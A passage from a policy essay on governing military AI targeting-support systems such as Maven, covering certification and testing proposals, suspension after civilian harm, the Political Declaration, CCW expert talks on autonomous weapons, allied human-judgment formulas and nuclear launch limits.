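ARI wants suppliers to obtain certification before they win a contract, by showing that their systems meet standards including robustness, human oversight and explainability. It reasons that the design largely fixes what an operator can see and do, and is difficult to correct once the military has started using the system. That is a good argument for checking screens and records early, but a certificate for the software would not show how tired staff use it. The assessment would need a trial with real operators that counted how many of the system's errors they caught. Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring such a trial, as it would require tests of how people and machines work together, and tests in places with a realistic civilian presence.

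Hudson's proposal to suspend a system in comparable missions after grave civilian harm would go further than the law of war. Article 57 requires commanders to cancel an attack they realise is unlawful, but not to stop using the software that recommended it. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

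A pause in the middle of a war could lead to deaths. Staff might have to return to slower and possibly less accurate methods, and an enemy would have a reason to exaggerate or fake civilian deaths. These risks depend on how much the military has to suspend. After Minab, it could have paused strikes on fixed sites with old entries while continuing to use Maven against missile launchers.

### What states have accepted

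In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, but it calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to military AI in general, including decision support.

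The text is unusual among international texts because it names automation bias and mentions the people who give approval. But it commits states to training those people, so a state can comply even if a trained officer then approves without checking. In Skitka's experiment, such training reduced only commission errors.

Talks on binding rules have been slower. A UN group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for about a decade. In 2023 its members agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use, and train its operators. The limits on targets and use are roughly those a commander would set in an advance authorisation.

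By September 2026 the group had a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the role of humans, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Earlier proposals to the group included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. States have disagreed more about which weapons count as autonomous and whether new rules should be binding. The automation bias measures are probably not the main obstacle, since a careful military would want to take most of them anyway. The United States and Russia have resisted a new treaty, and the group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

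Like the Pentagon's directive, the group's work covers autonomous weapons but leaves out software that only gives advice. The UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026 were wider and covered systems like Maven, though they don't bind anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, covers the use of AI to choose targets, decide how much force to apply and judge the likely civilian harm.

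Close allies don't share a single standard. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase would settle whether a ten-second approval was enough. American and British officers reviewing the same recommendation would get more help from their shared duty to verify the target as far as feasible.

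### Nuclear weapons

States have agreed most easily about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty. It did not address the software that warns of an attack, so a leader who believed a false alarm and ordered a launch three minutes later would still have complied with it.

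The Senate committee's draft would write a similar principle into American law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting. The committee left that out, so AI could still help draw up the list of nuclear targets a president approves.
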